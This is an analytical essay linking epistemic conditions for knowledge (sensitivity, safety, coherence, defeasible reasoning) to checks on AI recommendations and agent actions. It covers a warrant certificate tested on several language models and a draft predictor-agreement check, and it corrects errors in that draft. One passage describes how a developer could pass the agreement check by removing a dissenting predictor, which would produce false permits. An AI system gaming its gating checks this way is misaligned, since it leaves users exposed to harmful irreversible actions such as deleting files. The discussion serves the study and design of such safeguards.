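Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that you know a claim only if you would not believe it if it were false, a condition philosophers call sensitivity. You know that there is a tree in your garden because, if nobody had planted one, you would look out and not believe it was there. Of the situations in which the claim is false, Nozick considers only the one most like the actual situation. You might also believe in the tree if scientists kept your brain in a vat and fed it images of a garden, but that situation is too remote to count.

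Comesaña describes a counterexample to this condition in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*. You leave a glass of ice water outside at noon on a typical July day in Tucson, and a couple of hours later you believe the ice has melted. If by some fluke it had not, you would still believe it had. Your belief is insensitive, but you clearly know the ice has melted.

Ernest Sosa therefore replaced sensitivity with safety, the condition that you know a claim only if you could not easily have believed it falsely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* applies this to an example from Bertrand Russell, in which someone looks at a clock at noon and it reads noon, but it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If she had looked a few minutes sooner, she would have been wrong about the time, so her true belief is unsafe. The belief about the ice is safe,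 because ice could not easily have survived that afternoon.

Timothy Williamson's version, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), tolerates no error in any similar case. If you look at a tree and believe it is exactly 600 inches tall, you don't know this even if you are right, because you would have believed the same of a tree an inch taller. Duncan Pritchard's version allows a few errors, but only in the less similar cases. Both versions depend on which cases count as similar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson thinks we can't settle this without already having some view about whether the person knows.

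Sosa later stopped treating safety as necessary for knowledge. In his counterexample, a joker controls both the colour of a surface and the lighting. He shows you a red surface in white light, but could just as easily have shown you a white one in red light. Sosa thinks you plausibly know the surface is red, although you could easily have been wrong. A designer may still want a check to require safety, because a user has reason to worry if the agent could easily have been wrong, even if it had knowledge.

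Keith DeRose treated the idea as a matter of degree in *Solving the Skeptical Problem* (1995). The more your situation could change with your belief still matching the truth, the stronger your position. Suppose two people read the correct time, one from a clock that runs only on mains power and the other from a clock that also has a backup battery. The second person would still be right after a power cut, so she is in the stronger position.

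A belief can be strong in this sense even if you would hold it whatever the facts were. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*, DeRose holds that you are in as strong a position to say that you are not a brain in a vat as to say that you have hands. But a brain in a vat would also believe that it wasn't one, so the belief is insensitive. Cogburn and Roland dispute this combination in *Strong, Therefore Sensitive*, arguing that, under certain conditions, such a belief is strong only if it is also sensitive.

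### Four categories and four tiers

Vardi and Sedoc apply DeRose's idea to recommendations. They borrow the term "warrant" from Plantinga but use it to mean the range of contexts in which a recommendation has support, whether or not anyone can say which answer is correct. They start with a choice between two options in a stated context. A refinement is a narrower context, and an extension is a wider or merely related one. If the question is about managers, "HR managers" is a refinement, while "employees" and "HR employees" are extensions.

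Nobody can observe warrant directly, so the certificate uses the model's behaviour as evidence. It has four tiers of tests:

- **Tier 0** repeats the question unchanged.
- **Tier 1** rewords it without changing the decision.
- **Tier 2** asks it about narrower contexts.
- **Tier 3** asks it about wider or related contexts.

Each test counts as a reversal if the model now prefers the other option. The earliest tier with a reversal determines the category:

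| Category | Where the recommendation has support | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | Not even in the original context | A reversal in tier 0 or 1 |
| Conditional Warrant | In the original context, but not in every reasonable refinement | No reversal before tier 2 |
| Basic Warrant | In the original context and every reasonable refinement, but not in every reasonable extension | No reversal before tier 3 |
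| Strong Warrant | In all of these contexts | No reversal |

Good results in a later tier can't make up for a reversal in an earlier one. The certificate also records the number of tests and reversals in each tier, so a user can see in which tiers the answer changed.

Vardi and Sedoc don't define "support" or "reasonable", and they point out that Williamson and Nozick left similar terms undefined. But they require people to decide whether a variation is reasonable without considering whether the recommendation survives it. On Williamson's view, by contrast, our judgments about knowledge help to settle which cases are similar. A test needs the stricter rule, because otherwise anyone could rescue a recommendation by dismissing every context where it failed as unreasonable.

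### The laptop or the tablet

One of Vardi and Sedoc's examples is the question "Is a laptop or a tablet preferable for college students?" To apply the certificate, the program first asks the model this question at temperature 0, a setting at which the model gives its most probable answer. Suppose the model answers "laptop". The program then compares all later answers with this one.

For tier 0, the program asks the model the same question ten more times at temperature 1, so that each answer is sampled according to its probability. The model answers "laptop" all ten times. The test is strict, because a model that chose the laptop 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

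For tier 1, the program swaps the two options, asks which device is worse, and then does both at once. The answer to "which is worse" should be "tablet", so the program doesn't count it as a reversal. The program also replaces a word with a close synonym, such as "university" for "college". A model that tends to pick the first option would probably fail this tier.

For tier 2, another language model writes eight narrower contexts, such as engineering students, law students and students of life drawing. Suppose the model being tested recommends a tablet for life drawing and a laptop for everyone else. The recommendation then gets Conditional Warrant, and the user can see from the certificate that she needs to find out what the student is studying. If it is engineering, she can rerun the test with engineering students as the original context.

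Tier 3 uses eight wider or related contexts, such as students in general or high-school students. In this run, its results can't change the category. If the model had recommended a laptop in all eight narrower contexts and a tablet for high-school students, the category would have been Basic Warrant. The user could then rely on the advice for college students but should not extend it to a younger sibling in high school. If the model had recommended a laptop in every context, the category would have been Strong Warrant. The whole procedure takes about 31 queries to the model, plus the work of writing the variations.

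### How well the categories matched other judgments

Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 questions on 22 topics from real chatbot conversations, choosing topics without an easily checked right answer. They tested seven models on all 100. They also assembled 40 questions in ten sets of four, with one question per category in each set. Subject experts wrote half of the sets and reviewed the other half, and the categories were final before any model was tested on the questions. The two older Llama models were no longer available for this second test, so it covered the other five models and Llama 4 Scout.

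Eighteen people compared 24 of the variations with the original questions to check whether the variations were of the right kind. For 23 of the 24, most people chose the intended relationship, such as "narrower". Individual judgments were right 98% of the time for narrower contexts, 79% for rewordings and 72% for extensions. This supports the labels, but the 24 were a small sample of roughly 2,000 variations. The participants also judged only how the contexts were related, not whether the narrower contexts were reasonable or whether important ones were missing.

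On the 40 questions, the average category assigned to each group never fell as the experts' category rose. A statistical test for this trend gave a significant result for five of the six models. The exception was GPT-4.1 nano, which gave 36 of the 40 questions No Warrant. Exact matches were less common:

| Model | No Warrant, of 100 questions | Exact match with experts' category | Correlation with human agreement |
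|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 37.5% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 55% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 30% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 52.5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | – | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | – | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 40% | – |

A program that put every question in the same category would match the experts 25% of the time, so 30% is a poor result and 60% a fairly good one. The direction of the errors matters too, because a category that overstates the support can lead someone to rely on bad advice. If the categories are numbered 0 to 3, the published averages imply that the certificates from GPT-5.6 Sol, which matched the experts best, were too high by a total of 16 steps and too low by 6. Those from Claude Haiku 4.5 were too high by 6 steps and too low by 34.

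The last column compares the categories by how much people agreed. Between 20 and 22 people answered each of the 100 questions, and the agreement score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous answer. Vardi and Sedoc expected more agreement on questions with stronger warrant, because people often answer with different contexts in mind. One person may answer the laptop question thinking of an engineering student she knows, and another thinking of his child in high school. This difference shouldn't affect their answers if the same option is better in every context.

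The correlation was positive for all seven models and significant for all except Llama 3.1 8B. It hardly changed when Vardi and Sedoc allowed for how long people took to answer, so the categories don't seem to measure only difficulty. But when a different model wrote the variations under revised instructions, the correlation fell for all five models with results from both versions, including from 0.41 to 0.28 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower correlations were still significant, which Vardi and Sedoc take as a sign of robustness, but the drop also shows that the result depends on which model writes the variations.

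The tiers also differed in how much they helped predict human agreement. Adding the rewordings to plain repetition improved the prediction for six models, and adding the narrower contexts improved it further for four. Adding the wider contexts made no significant difference for any model. Few recommendations were classified as Basic, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the evidence for separating Basic from Strong Warrant is weaker than for the other distinctions.

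### Is it better than asking for confidence?

Asking the model how sure it is takes much less compute than testing its answer in different contexts. Vardi and Sedoc did this for every question, but the stated confidence often did not match the category. One question was whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 for a venue with 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence in their answers, then reversed them when the program repeated or reworded the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence in its answer about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but that answer passed every test.

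Adding the category to confidence improved predictions of human agreement, by amounts that varied widely between models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of variation explained rose from 16% with confidence alone to 35% with both measures. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 31% to 35%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 20% to 23%, which could have been chance. About thirty extra queries seem like a lot for gains as small as the last two. The certificate's main advantage may be that it shows the user where the answer changes, which a single confidence number can't do.

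### What eight probes can show

A recommendation passes tier 2 if none of eight narrower contexts, called probes, reverses it. Suppose the probes are drawn independently and at random from all the narrower contexts that matter, and the recommendation would reverse in a share *r* of those contexts. The chance of seeing no reversal is then (1 − *r*)^8, which is 5% when *r* is about 0.31. So eight probes without a reversal are compatible, at 95% confidence, with reversals in up to about 31% of contexts. Lowering this limit to 5% would take 59 probes without a reversal, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

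The probes aren't independent draws, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all eight in one conversation, in which the program kept asking for contexts different from the earlier ones. This may spread the probes more widely than random sampling would. But if the model never produces a context with students who draw, asking for more probes may not help, and the 31% gives no information about contexts the model would never produce. Vardi and Sedoc accept that gaps in coverage can only make the category too high. They suggest that organisations use expert knowledge to write the probes and let decision-makers add their own.

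No sample can verify Basic Warrant as defined, either, because the definition requires support in every reasonable refinement. It resembles Williamson's version of safety, which allows no errors in similar cases. A sample can at best support a claim closer to Pritchard's, that there are few errors. What the categories mean also depends on the number of probes. If a recommendation reverses in 5% of narrower contexts, it has a 66% chance of surviving eight independent probes but less than a 5% chance of surviving 59. Adding probes will therefore move recommendations into lower categories even though they are no worse, so certificates are comparable only if they use the same number of probes.

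### The same answer or the right answer

Safety requires a belief to be true in similar cases, but the certificate checks only whether the model's preference stays the same. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's answer in context *x*, and *t*(*x*) the right answer, if there is one. The closest equivalent of safety would test whether *m*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) in each context, whereas the certificate tests whether *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*₀), where *x*₀ is the original context.

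The two tests agree when the model is right in the original context and the right answer never changes. If the right answer changes and the model's recommendation changes with it, the certificate correctly records a reversal, because the original recommendation has a limited range. The serious problem arises when the model is wrong in the original context and stays wrong. A model that recommends the worse device in every context and every wording gets Strong Warrant. DeRose's strong beliefs may also stay the same whatever happens, but they have to match the truth, which the certificate doesn't require.

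Vardi and Sedoc distinguish the warrant of a recommendation from the certificate's estimate of it, and accept that more probes will not correct a model that is systematically wrong. They describe an extreme case, a "stubborn" model that gives every recommendation Strong Warrant, and suggest testing models on varied questions before using them. Such testing would expose a model that is stubborn about everything, but would miss one that behaves normally on most topics and has a fixed false belief about one of them, such as a drug dose.

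Their best evidence comes from the 40 questions. Experts placed 30 of them above No Warrant and named the better option for each. Whenever a model's certificate on one of these 30 was also above No Warrant, its recommendation agreed with the experts'. That is encouraging, but the experts chose questions on which they had a clear view. The test was not designed to look for harder cases for the certificate, where many models share the same misconception.

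Human agreement can't fill this gap. The agreement score doesn't depend on which option people chose, so a model that firmly recommended the opposite of a unanimous human answer would still raise the correlation. Even a score that counted only agreement with the model wouldn't fill the gap, because people can share a false belief, and a model that learned from their writing may share it.

People can also disagree about a question that has a good answer. When asked whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, 14 people chose one option and 8 the other, but five of the seven models' recommendations got Basic Warrant. This lowers the correlation even though the models may well have been right. The human data can support a more modest claim, that the categories reflect something about the questions and not only the tendencies of one model. Learning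 whether a Strong Warrant recommendation is more likely to be right requires comparing recommendations with known answers or later outcomes.

### Using the certificate before an agent acts

Vardi and Sedoc designed the certificate to help people decide how far to rely on advice. They say it should be one input to that decision and not "a standalone action rule", since the same certificate may be enough for a low-stakes, reversible choice but not for a risky one. They leave to future research whether the certificate improves people's decisions.

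To turn it into a check, a designer would first have to express each act as a choice between two options, such as deleting a folder or leaving it alone. The program would then need to present variations of the situation to the model without acting on its answers. The designer would also have to decide what each category permits. With No Warrant, the agent could ask the user, though this would cause needless questions when the options are about equally good. With Conditional Warrant, it could find out which narrower context it is in. With Basic or Strong Warrant, it could be allowed to act if the possible loss is small enough, but to set that limit the designer would need to know how often recommendations in each category turn out to be wrong. At 31 queries per decision, a task with twenty decisions would need about 620 queries.

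The flight reservation experiment suggests how such a check might help. The newest models almost always acted when the second reservation was hidden, and repeating or rewording the request would probably not have changed that. But they never acted when they could see both reservations, so a tier 2 probe that added a second one would probably have reversed the decision. The certificate would then have shown Conditional Warrant, and the agent would have known to check for a second reservation.

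For almost any irreversible act, some more specific context would reverse the recommendation to do it. If the recommendation had to survive every such context, the agent would never act, just as a cash machine would never pay out if it first had to rule out every possible fault. The designer therefore has to exclude contexts that the agent's evidence has already ruled out, and decide which of the others are likely enough to be worth checking.

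## Requiring that an agent's internal predictors agree

Vardi and Sedoc's certificate relies on asking one model many versions of a question. A designer could instead put the same question to several predictors and let the agent act only if they agree. *Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities* (Tanwisuth, 2025) proposes a check of this kind for agents whose parts disagree about what to do. The goal is to turn the question of when such an agent is justified in acting into "concrete computational checkpoints". Tanwisuth defines two conditions and claims that together they are necessary and sufficient for justification.

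The paper is an unreviewed draft from July 2025 that Tanwisuth shared as a work in progress. Tanwisuth's *Curriculum Vitae* from late 2025 lists a successor as in preparation. A later funding proposal, *Alignment as epistemic system governance under compression*, calls the two conditions a "dual-gate criterion" and plans tests in simple choice problems, the cooking game Overcooked and small language-model tasks. The proposal, which nobody funded, still lists the paper as in preparation. For now, the case for the check rests on its definitions and one worked example.

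### Conflict between parts and conflict within them

Tanwisuth takes the term "well-founded" from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised the project. Ngo thinks of an intelligent agent as a coalition of smaller agents that partly cooperate and partly compete. The coalition is coherent if it acts as though it had consistent goals and beliefs. It is well-founded to the extent that conflicts between its members don't cause conflicts inside those members.

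Ngo illustrates well-foundedness with divided countries. If the east of a country quarrels with the west but each half is united, the two can separate and make peace. A country with two hostile factions in every town is less well-founded, because the quarrel divides each town as well. A dictatorship such as North Korea can be very coherent but poorly founded, because it suppresses disagreement without resolving it. Ngo admits that he can't yet define well-foundedness precisely.

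In Tanwisuth's draft, a decision is well-founded if disagreements among an agent's predictors make almost no difference to what the agent does. This definition is precise, but it describes a different property, closer to what Ngo calls coherence. The funding proposal also explains well-foundedness as "internal coherence". The definition doesn't cover conflict inside a predictor, since each predictor only supplies numbers.

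The method comes from game theory. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Who Needs to Know?* (2023), by Niklas Lauffer and colleagues, shows how to separate the information about a partner that matters for coordinating well from the information that doesn't. If you're cooking with a partner and your best move is the same whichever ingredient they fetch first, you don't need to know which it will be. Tanwisuth applies the same idea to the predictors inside one agent.

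### From scores to a policy

Tanwisuth calls the predictors "experts", although they are programs or parts of programs. Each expert scores every available action between 0 and 1. A profile is the full set of scores from all the experts. The agent makes a single decision and gets no feedback on it.

The agent averages the experts' scores and converts the averages into a policy, which here means a probability for each action. It uses the softmax function. If *S*(*a*) is the average score of action *a*, its probability is

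π(*a*) = exp(*S*(*a*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*S*(*b*)/*τ*),

where the sum covers all actions *b*. The number *τ*, called the temperature, sets how strongly the agent favours higher scores. Suppose the assistant can delete a folder or ask the user, and the average scores are 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.2, the scores become 3 and 2, their exponentials are 20.1 and 7.4, and the assistant deletes with a probability of 73%. At a temperature of 1, it would delete with a probability of only 55%.

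Both conditions compare policies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For policies *P* and *R*, it is

KL(*P* ‖ *R*) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*R*(*a*)).

The divergence is 0 if the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence of the 73% policy from an even split is 0.111, and in the opposite order it is 0.120.

### Sufficiency and stability

An agent with many experts may not keep every score. It may reduce the profile to a summary, such as the average or a list of each expert's favourite action. Two profiles with the same summary are then merged, in the sense that the agent can no longer tell them apart. Sufficiency requires merged profiles to lead to nearly the same policy:

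max KL(π(· | *Q*) ‖ π(· | *Q*′)) < *ε*,

where the maximum covers all profiles *Q* and *Q*′ with the agent's current summary, and *ε* is a small threshold.

Suppose the summary records only that both experts prefer deleting to asking. Both might have scored deleting 0.9 and asking 0.1, or deleting 0.55 and asking 0.45. At a temperature of 0.2, the assistant should delete with a probability of 98% in the first case and 62% in the second. The divergence between these two policies is 0.39 or 0.87, depending on which comes first. With a threshold of 0.01, the summary fails because it omits how strongly the experts prefer deleting, which affects the decision.

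Stability concerns how much the agent trusts each expert. Instead of a plain average, it could use a weighted one, with weights *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on that add up to 1. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp((*W*₁*Q*₁(*a*) + *W*₂*Q*₂(*a*) + …)/*τ*). Stability requires all admissible weightings to lead to nearly the same policy:

max KL(π_*W* ‖ π_*W*′) < *ε*,

where the maximum covers all pairs of weightings in the admissible set.

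Tanwisuth suggests three ways to build that set of weights. It can favour experts with better records, favour experts whose predictions vary less, or include all weightings within a fixed distance of equal weights. Because the setting provides no feedback, the records would have to come from earlier tasks.

The result of the check depends heavily on the size of the set of allowed weights. Suppose one expert scores deleting 0.9 and asking 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. If the weights can range from 60–40 to 40–60, the probability of deletion ranges from 69% to 31%, and the divergence of 0.30 is far above the threshold. If they can range only from 51–49 to 49–51, the divergence is 0.003 and the act passes the check, although the experts disagree as much as before.

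### Disagreement and uncertainty

A check based on Chow's rule abstains when the best answer is not probable enough, while Tanwisuth's check abstains when the experts disagree in a way that affects the policy. The two checks give different results when both experts score deleting and asking 0.5 each. The average scores are the same as for the opposed experts above, so a check that used only the averages would treat the cases alike. Checking stability distinguishes them, because reweighting two undecided experts does not change the average scores.

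A failed stability test is a good reason to gather more evidence. If one expert is nearly sure that a folder is empty and another is nearly sure that it isn't, at least one of them is badly wrong, and another look may show which. By contrast, when all the experts agree that a coin is fair, there may be nothing more to learn before the toss.

But the check permits the undecided experts' policy of deleting the folder half the time, because they agree that the evidence is weak. Tanwisuth and Leja's *Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions* (2025), a workshop paper, proposes abstaining when the best action has only a small lead over the others. It leaves open how to set the required lead when people disagree about how bad errors and abstentions are. The lead also doesn't show whether the best action is good. Softmax gives the same policy for scores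 of 0.9 and 0.8 as for 0.2 and 0.1, so the experts may all give every action a low score and still pass the check.

The threshold *ε* also doesn't depend on the consequences of the actions. Suppose the policy under one weighting has a 50% chance of permanently erasing a folder, and the policy under another has a 57% chance. The divergence is just under 0.01, so this pair passes. If the folder holds 600 minutes of work, their average losses differ by 42 minutes. In the funding proposal, Tanwisuth correctly argues that a small divergence limits how much value the agent can lose by using a summary. But the limit grows with the range of possible losses, and it covers only the difference between two policies, so both could still be bad.

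Stability can also block acts that every expert scores highly. Suppose one expert scores moving a folder to the recycle bin 0.9 and archiving it 0.8, the other reverses those scores, and both score erasing it 0. Each expert scores the other's top choice only 0.1 below its own. But if the designer allows weightings that put all the weight on one expert, the divergence is 0.12, twelve times the threshold, and the assistant does nothing. Tanwisuth names excessive abstention as a likely way for the project to fail.

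### Recomputing the example

The draft illustrates both conditions with three experts, three actions, a temperature of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.01. In the first profile, every expert scores the actions 1, 0 and 0. The second profile is the same except that expert 2 gives the second action 0.1. Tanwisuth reports divergences of 0.019 for sufficiency and 0.041 for stability and concludes that the agent must abstain, but the arithmetic is wrong.

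For the first profile, the averages are 1, 0 and 0. Dividing by 0.2 gives 5, 0 and 0, and the exponentials are 148.41, 1 and 1, which add up to 150.41. The leading action therefore gets 148.41/150.41, or about 0.987, not the 0.88 in the draft. For the second profile, the averages are 1, 0.033 and 0, so the exponentials are 148.41, 1.18 and 1. If the agent trusts only expert 2, they are 148.41, 1.65 and 1. These are the resulting policies:

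| Scores used | Probabilities in the draft | Correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first profile, or expert 1 alone | 0.88, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.9867, 0.0066, 0.0066 |
| Average of the second profile | 0.82, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.9855, 0.0078, 0.0066 |
| Expert 2 alone | 0.78, 0.16, 0.06 | 0.9825, 0.0109, 0.0066 |

The divergence between the two averages, with one term for each action, is 0.00119 − 0.00110 + 0.00001, or about 0.0001. The divergence between expert 1 and expert 2 is 0.00425 − 0.00330 + 0.00003, or about 0.001, and in the opposite order it is 0.0012. All three values are well below 0.01, so both checks permit the act that, according to the draft, they refuse.

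The draft's own rounded probabilities give divergences of 0.021 and 0.047, not 0.019 and 0.041, so rounding doesn't explain the error. Expert 2's small deviation raises the probability of the second action only from 0.66% to 0.78%, although Tanwisuth writes that it doubles the probability. A different temperature wouldn't fix the example either, because the larger divergence is at most about 0.0024 at any temperature. For the stability check to stop the act at a temperature of 0.2, expert 2 would have to give the second action a little over 0.23 instead of 0.1.

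A wrong example doesn't refute the definitions, and a designer could easily build an example in which the checks stop the agent. But the error shows how hard it is to choose *ε* by intuition, because Tanwisuth chose numbers meant to show a troubling disagreement and the check treats that disagreement as negligible.

### Tests that cannot fail

The example has another problem, even with correct arithmetic. A test of sufficiency compares profiles that the summary merges. Here the summary is the average, and the two profiles have different averages, so the summary doesn't merge them and their divergence has no bearing on sufficiency.

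Choosing another pair of profiles would not help, because the agent computes its policy from the average, so any two profiles with the same average lead to the same policy. The divergence is always 0, and an averaging summary always passes. The sufficiency check can fail only when the summary leaves out something the policy depends on, as with the assistant that recorded only each expert's favourite action.

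The stability test has a similar problem when the designer uses the draft's Algorithm 2 to choose the admissible weightings. The algorithm starts with equal weights, then goes through the three suggested sets in turn and adds each one only if the divergence over all the weightings collected so far stays below *ε*. A stability test on the resulting weightings can't fail, because the algorithm has already excluded every set that would make it fail.

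With the two opposed experts from before, the set of weightings from 60–40 to 40–60 would produce a divergence of 0.30, so the algorithm rejects it. If it rejects the other sets too, only the equal weighting is left. A single weighting has nothing to diverge from, so the test passes and the assistant deletes the folder half the time. The more the experts disagree, the fewer weightings the algorithm tests, although Tanwisuth presents it as a way to get "maximal robustness".

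The designer can easily repair this by fixing the admissible weightings before seeing any scores, or by having the agent abstain whenever the algorithm rejects a set. Elsewhere in the draft, Tanwisuth recommends simply combining the three sets, and a test over that combination can fail.

When there are too many profiles or weightings to compare, the draft proposes testing a random sample of pairs and gives a formula for the possible error. For three actions at a temperature of 0.2, the true divergence can exceed the estimate by up to 5*δ*, where *δ* is a precision that the designer chooses. Tanwisuth recommends 100 to 1,000 samples and a *δ* between 0.01 and 0.1 for at least 99% confidence. At best, these settings give only 96% confidence that the error is below 0.5, which is fifty times the threshold. Reducing the error to 0.01 with 99% confidence would take about 3.2 million samples. With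 only a handful of weightings, a designer can compare every pair exactly instead.

### When the experts share a mistake

Suppose the designer makes all these repairs, but the assistant's three experts read the same stored directory listing. The listing is an hour out of date and shows the folder as empty, though it now contains files. Each expert scores deleting 0.95 and asking 0.05. Every weighting gives the same policy, so the stability divergence is 0, the best possible result, and the assistant almost always deletes the folder. The draft even includes a shortcut that skips the tests when the experts' scores are nearly identical.

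Coherentists have long faced the same difficulty, because a person's beliefs could fit together perfectly and still have no connection to the world. Philosophers call this the isolation objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a variation, the alternative systems objection. For any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is just as coherent but contradicts it, and if coherence were enough for justification, both would be justified. Likewise, three experts pass Tanwisuth's check whether they all favour deletion or all oppose it.

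So Tanwisuth's claim that the two conditions are sufficient for justification can't be right, at least if justification depends at all on the folder. A defender could reply that the draft is about when a divided agent is ready to act as one, not whether its beliefs are well supported. On that reading the check is reasonable, but it leaves out most of what philosophers mean by justification.

Combining experts can even make them more confident without new evidence. Tanwisuth's weighted softmax is a case of logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's probabilities to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies them across experts, and rescales the products to add up to 1. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, studies when such a pool benefits all its members. It scores each outcome for a member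 by the logarithm of the probability that member gave it. The member benefits if its average score is higher for outcomes drawn from the pool than for outcomes drawn from its own distribution.

Suppose two experts both give outcome A 90%, but one gives B 7.5% and C 2.5%, while the other reverses those two figures. With equal weights, the pool gives A 91.2%. Each expert's average log probability rises from −0.381 when weighted by its own forecast to −0.372 when weighted by the pool's, so both gain. Lee and colleagues prove that a pool can benefit every member this way only if there are at least three possible outcomes, and never if it just averages the probabilities. But the gain depends only on the members' own predictions, so both experts count as better off even if A is false.

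A developer who trained an agent to pass Tanwisuth's check could make this worse, because the easiest way to pass is to make the experts more alike, for example by training them on the same data or removing the one that keeps disagreeing. The assistant with the stale listing would have stopped if one expert had read the live disk and disagreed. Removing that expert would improve the agent's stability score and cause a false permit. Ngo's worry about suppressed dissent applies here, since the check uses only the scores, which don't show whether the experts resolved a disagreement or the developer removed it.

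### A special role for observation

Most influential coherentists answer the isolation objection by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. I. Lewis called them "supposed facts asserted", Nicholas Rescher "truth-candidates" and Laurence BonJour "cognitively spontaneous beliefs". BonJour's phrase refers to beliefs that occur to a person without inference, such as the belief that there is a tree ahead. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* notes, BonJour did not think in 1985 that coherence alone was sufficient for justification. Critics reply that if some beliefs count for more because of their link to experience, then justification no longer comes from coherence alone.

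Lewis's version, in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), compares beliefs to witnesses. If several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because they would be unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Suppose a folder is as likely to be empty as not, and three experts each judge this correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. If all three judge that it is empty, they are right with probability 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98.5%. If each were right only half the time, the probability would stay at 50%, so agreement can strengthen evidence only if each expert is somewhat reliable to begin with.

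Independence matters just as much. Suppose that 10% of the time, a shared fault makes every expert judge that the folder is empty, whatever it contains. If the three experts agree that the folder is empty, the probability that they are right is then only 84%. With ten such experts, it would fall to 66%, because ten independent experts would rarely all agree, so a unanimous answer would be more likely to come from the fault. Tanwisuth's check would treat both cases the same.

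The coherentist reply doesn't help the check as it stands, because nothing in the draft plays the role of experience. Tanwisuth describes the experts' scores as fixed inputs that may be "priors, heuristics, or biases", and the agent gets no feedback. BonJour's criterion wouldn't pick out the right experts either, because the agent receives every score without inferring it, including one that a language model made up.

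*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that learn from past cases which treatment to assign, and that can defer to an expert or a safe default. Its method finds the policies that perform close to the best on the data and abstains where those policies disagree. This rule resembles the stability test, but it compares only policies that perform well on real outcomes. The policies could still agree on a mistake if they all learned from the same misleading data.

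Without outcome data, the designer could reserve some of the weight for an expert that observes. For example, every admissible weighting might have to give at least half the weight to an expert that reads the live disk. If that expert scored deletion 0.05 and asking 0.95, while the experts with the stale listing gave the reverse, the probability of deletion would range from about 1% to 50%. The check would then make the assistant abstain. But the designer has to know which expert reads the live disk, and can't tell from the scores alone.

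## Requiring that no known objection stand

Tanwisuth's check keeps only the experts' scores. A check can also store the reasons for and against a claim and test whether any known objection is still unanswered. Pollock devised a procedure for this and implemented it in a program called OSCAR.

The procedure is for defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion while leaving the premises intact. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. If she then sees a black swan in Australia, she has to give up the conclusion but can still believe that the earlier swans were white. With a deductive argument, anyone who gives up the conclusion must also give up a premise.

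### Labelling the arguments

OSCAR builds arguments from its observations and stores them in a graph, which records what each conclusion is based on and which arguments support defeaters for steps in other arguments. It then labels each argument "defeated" or "undefeated". Pollock, in *OSCAR*, gives four rules for simple cases:

1. A conclusion is undefeated if it is a starting point, such as a sensor reading, or if at least one undefeated argument supports it.
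2. An argument is undefeated if all its steps are undefeated.
3. An argument is defeated if an undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of its steps.
4. An argument is undefeated if no undefeated argument supports a defeater for any of its steps.

Suppose an assistant that manages an office building is allowed to send the night guard home once the back door is locked. On Friday night, the door's sensor reads "locked", so the assistant concludes that the door is locked. This argument has no known objections yet, so it is undefeated.

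The assistant then reads a maintenance log entry from Monday that records the sensor as miscalibrated. It infers that the sensor is still miscalibrated. This conclusion is an undercutting defeater for the inference from the sensor reading to the conclusion about the door. Nothing attacks this second argument, so it is undefeated and the first one is defeated.

An entry from Wednesday records that a technician recalibrated the sensor. Monday's entry may have been perfectly correct, but it no longer supports the claim that the sensor is faulty on Friday. To update the labels, the assistant starts with the argument from the repair, which nothing attacks. That argument is undefeated, so the argument from the fault is defeated, and the argument from the reading is undefeated again. If a note from Thursday records that the technician recalibrated the wrong sensor, all three labels change once more:

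| Latest information | "The door is locked" (from the reading) | "The sensor is faulty" (from Monday's entry) | "The fault is gone" (from Wednesday's entry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday's reading | undefeated | – | – |
| Monday's entry | defeated | undefeated | – |
| Wednesday's entry | undefeated | defeated | undefeated |
| Thursday's note | defeated | undefeated | defeated |

If the assistant had stored a reading from Tuesday, Wednesday's repair would not make it reliable, because the sensor was still faulty when it took that reading.

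### When two arguments defeat each other

The four rules must start from an argument that nothing attacks, and sometimes there isn't one. In Pollock's example, you are in a windowless room. Jones tells you it is raining, Smith tells you it isn't, and you consider them equally reliable. Each argument is a rebutting defeater for the other. The rules allow two labellings, one in which Jones's argument is undefeated and one in which Smith's is. Both satisfy the condition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock’s System* that a conclusion is undefeated exactly when everything it directly rests on is undefeated and everything that attacks it is defeated.

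Pollock accepts an argument only if it is undefeated in every such labelling, so here you should believe neither man. Likewise, if a second, equally reliable sensor reported "unlocked", the assistant should form no belief about whether the door is locked, and the check should return "gather more".

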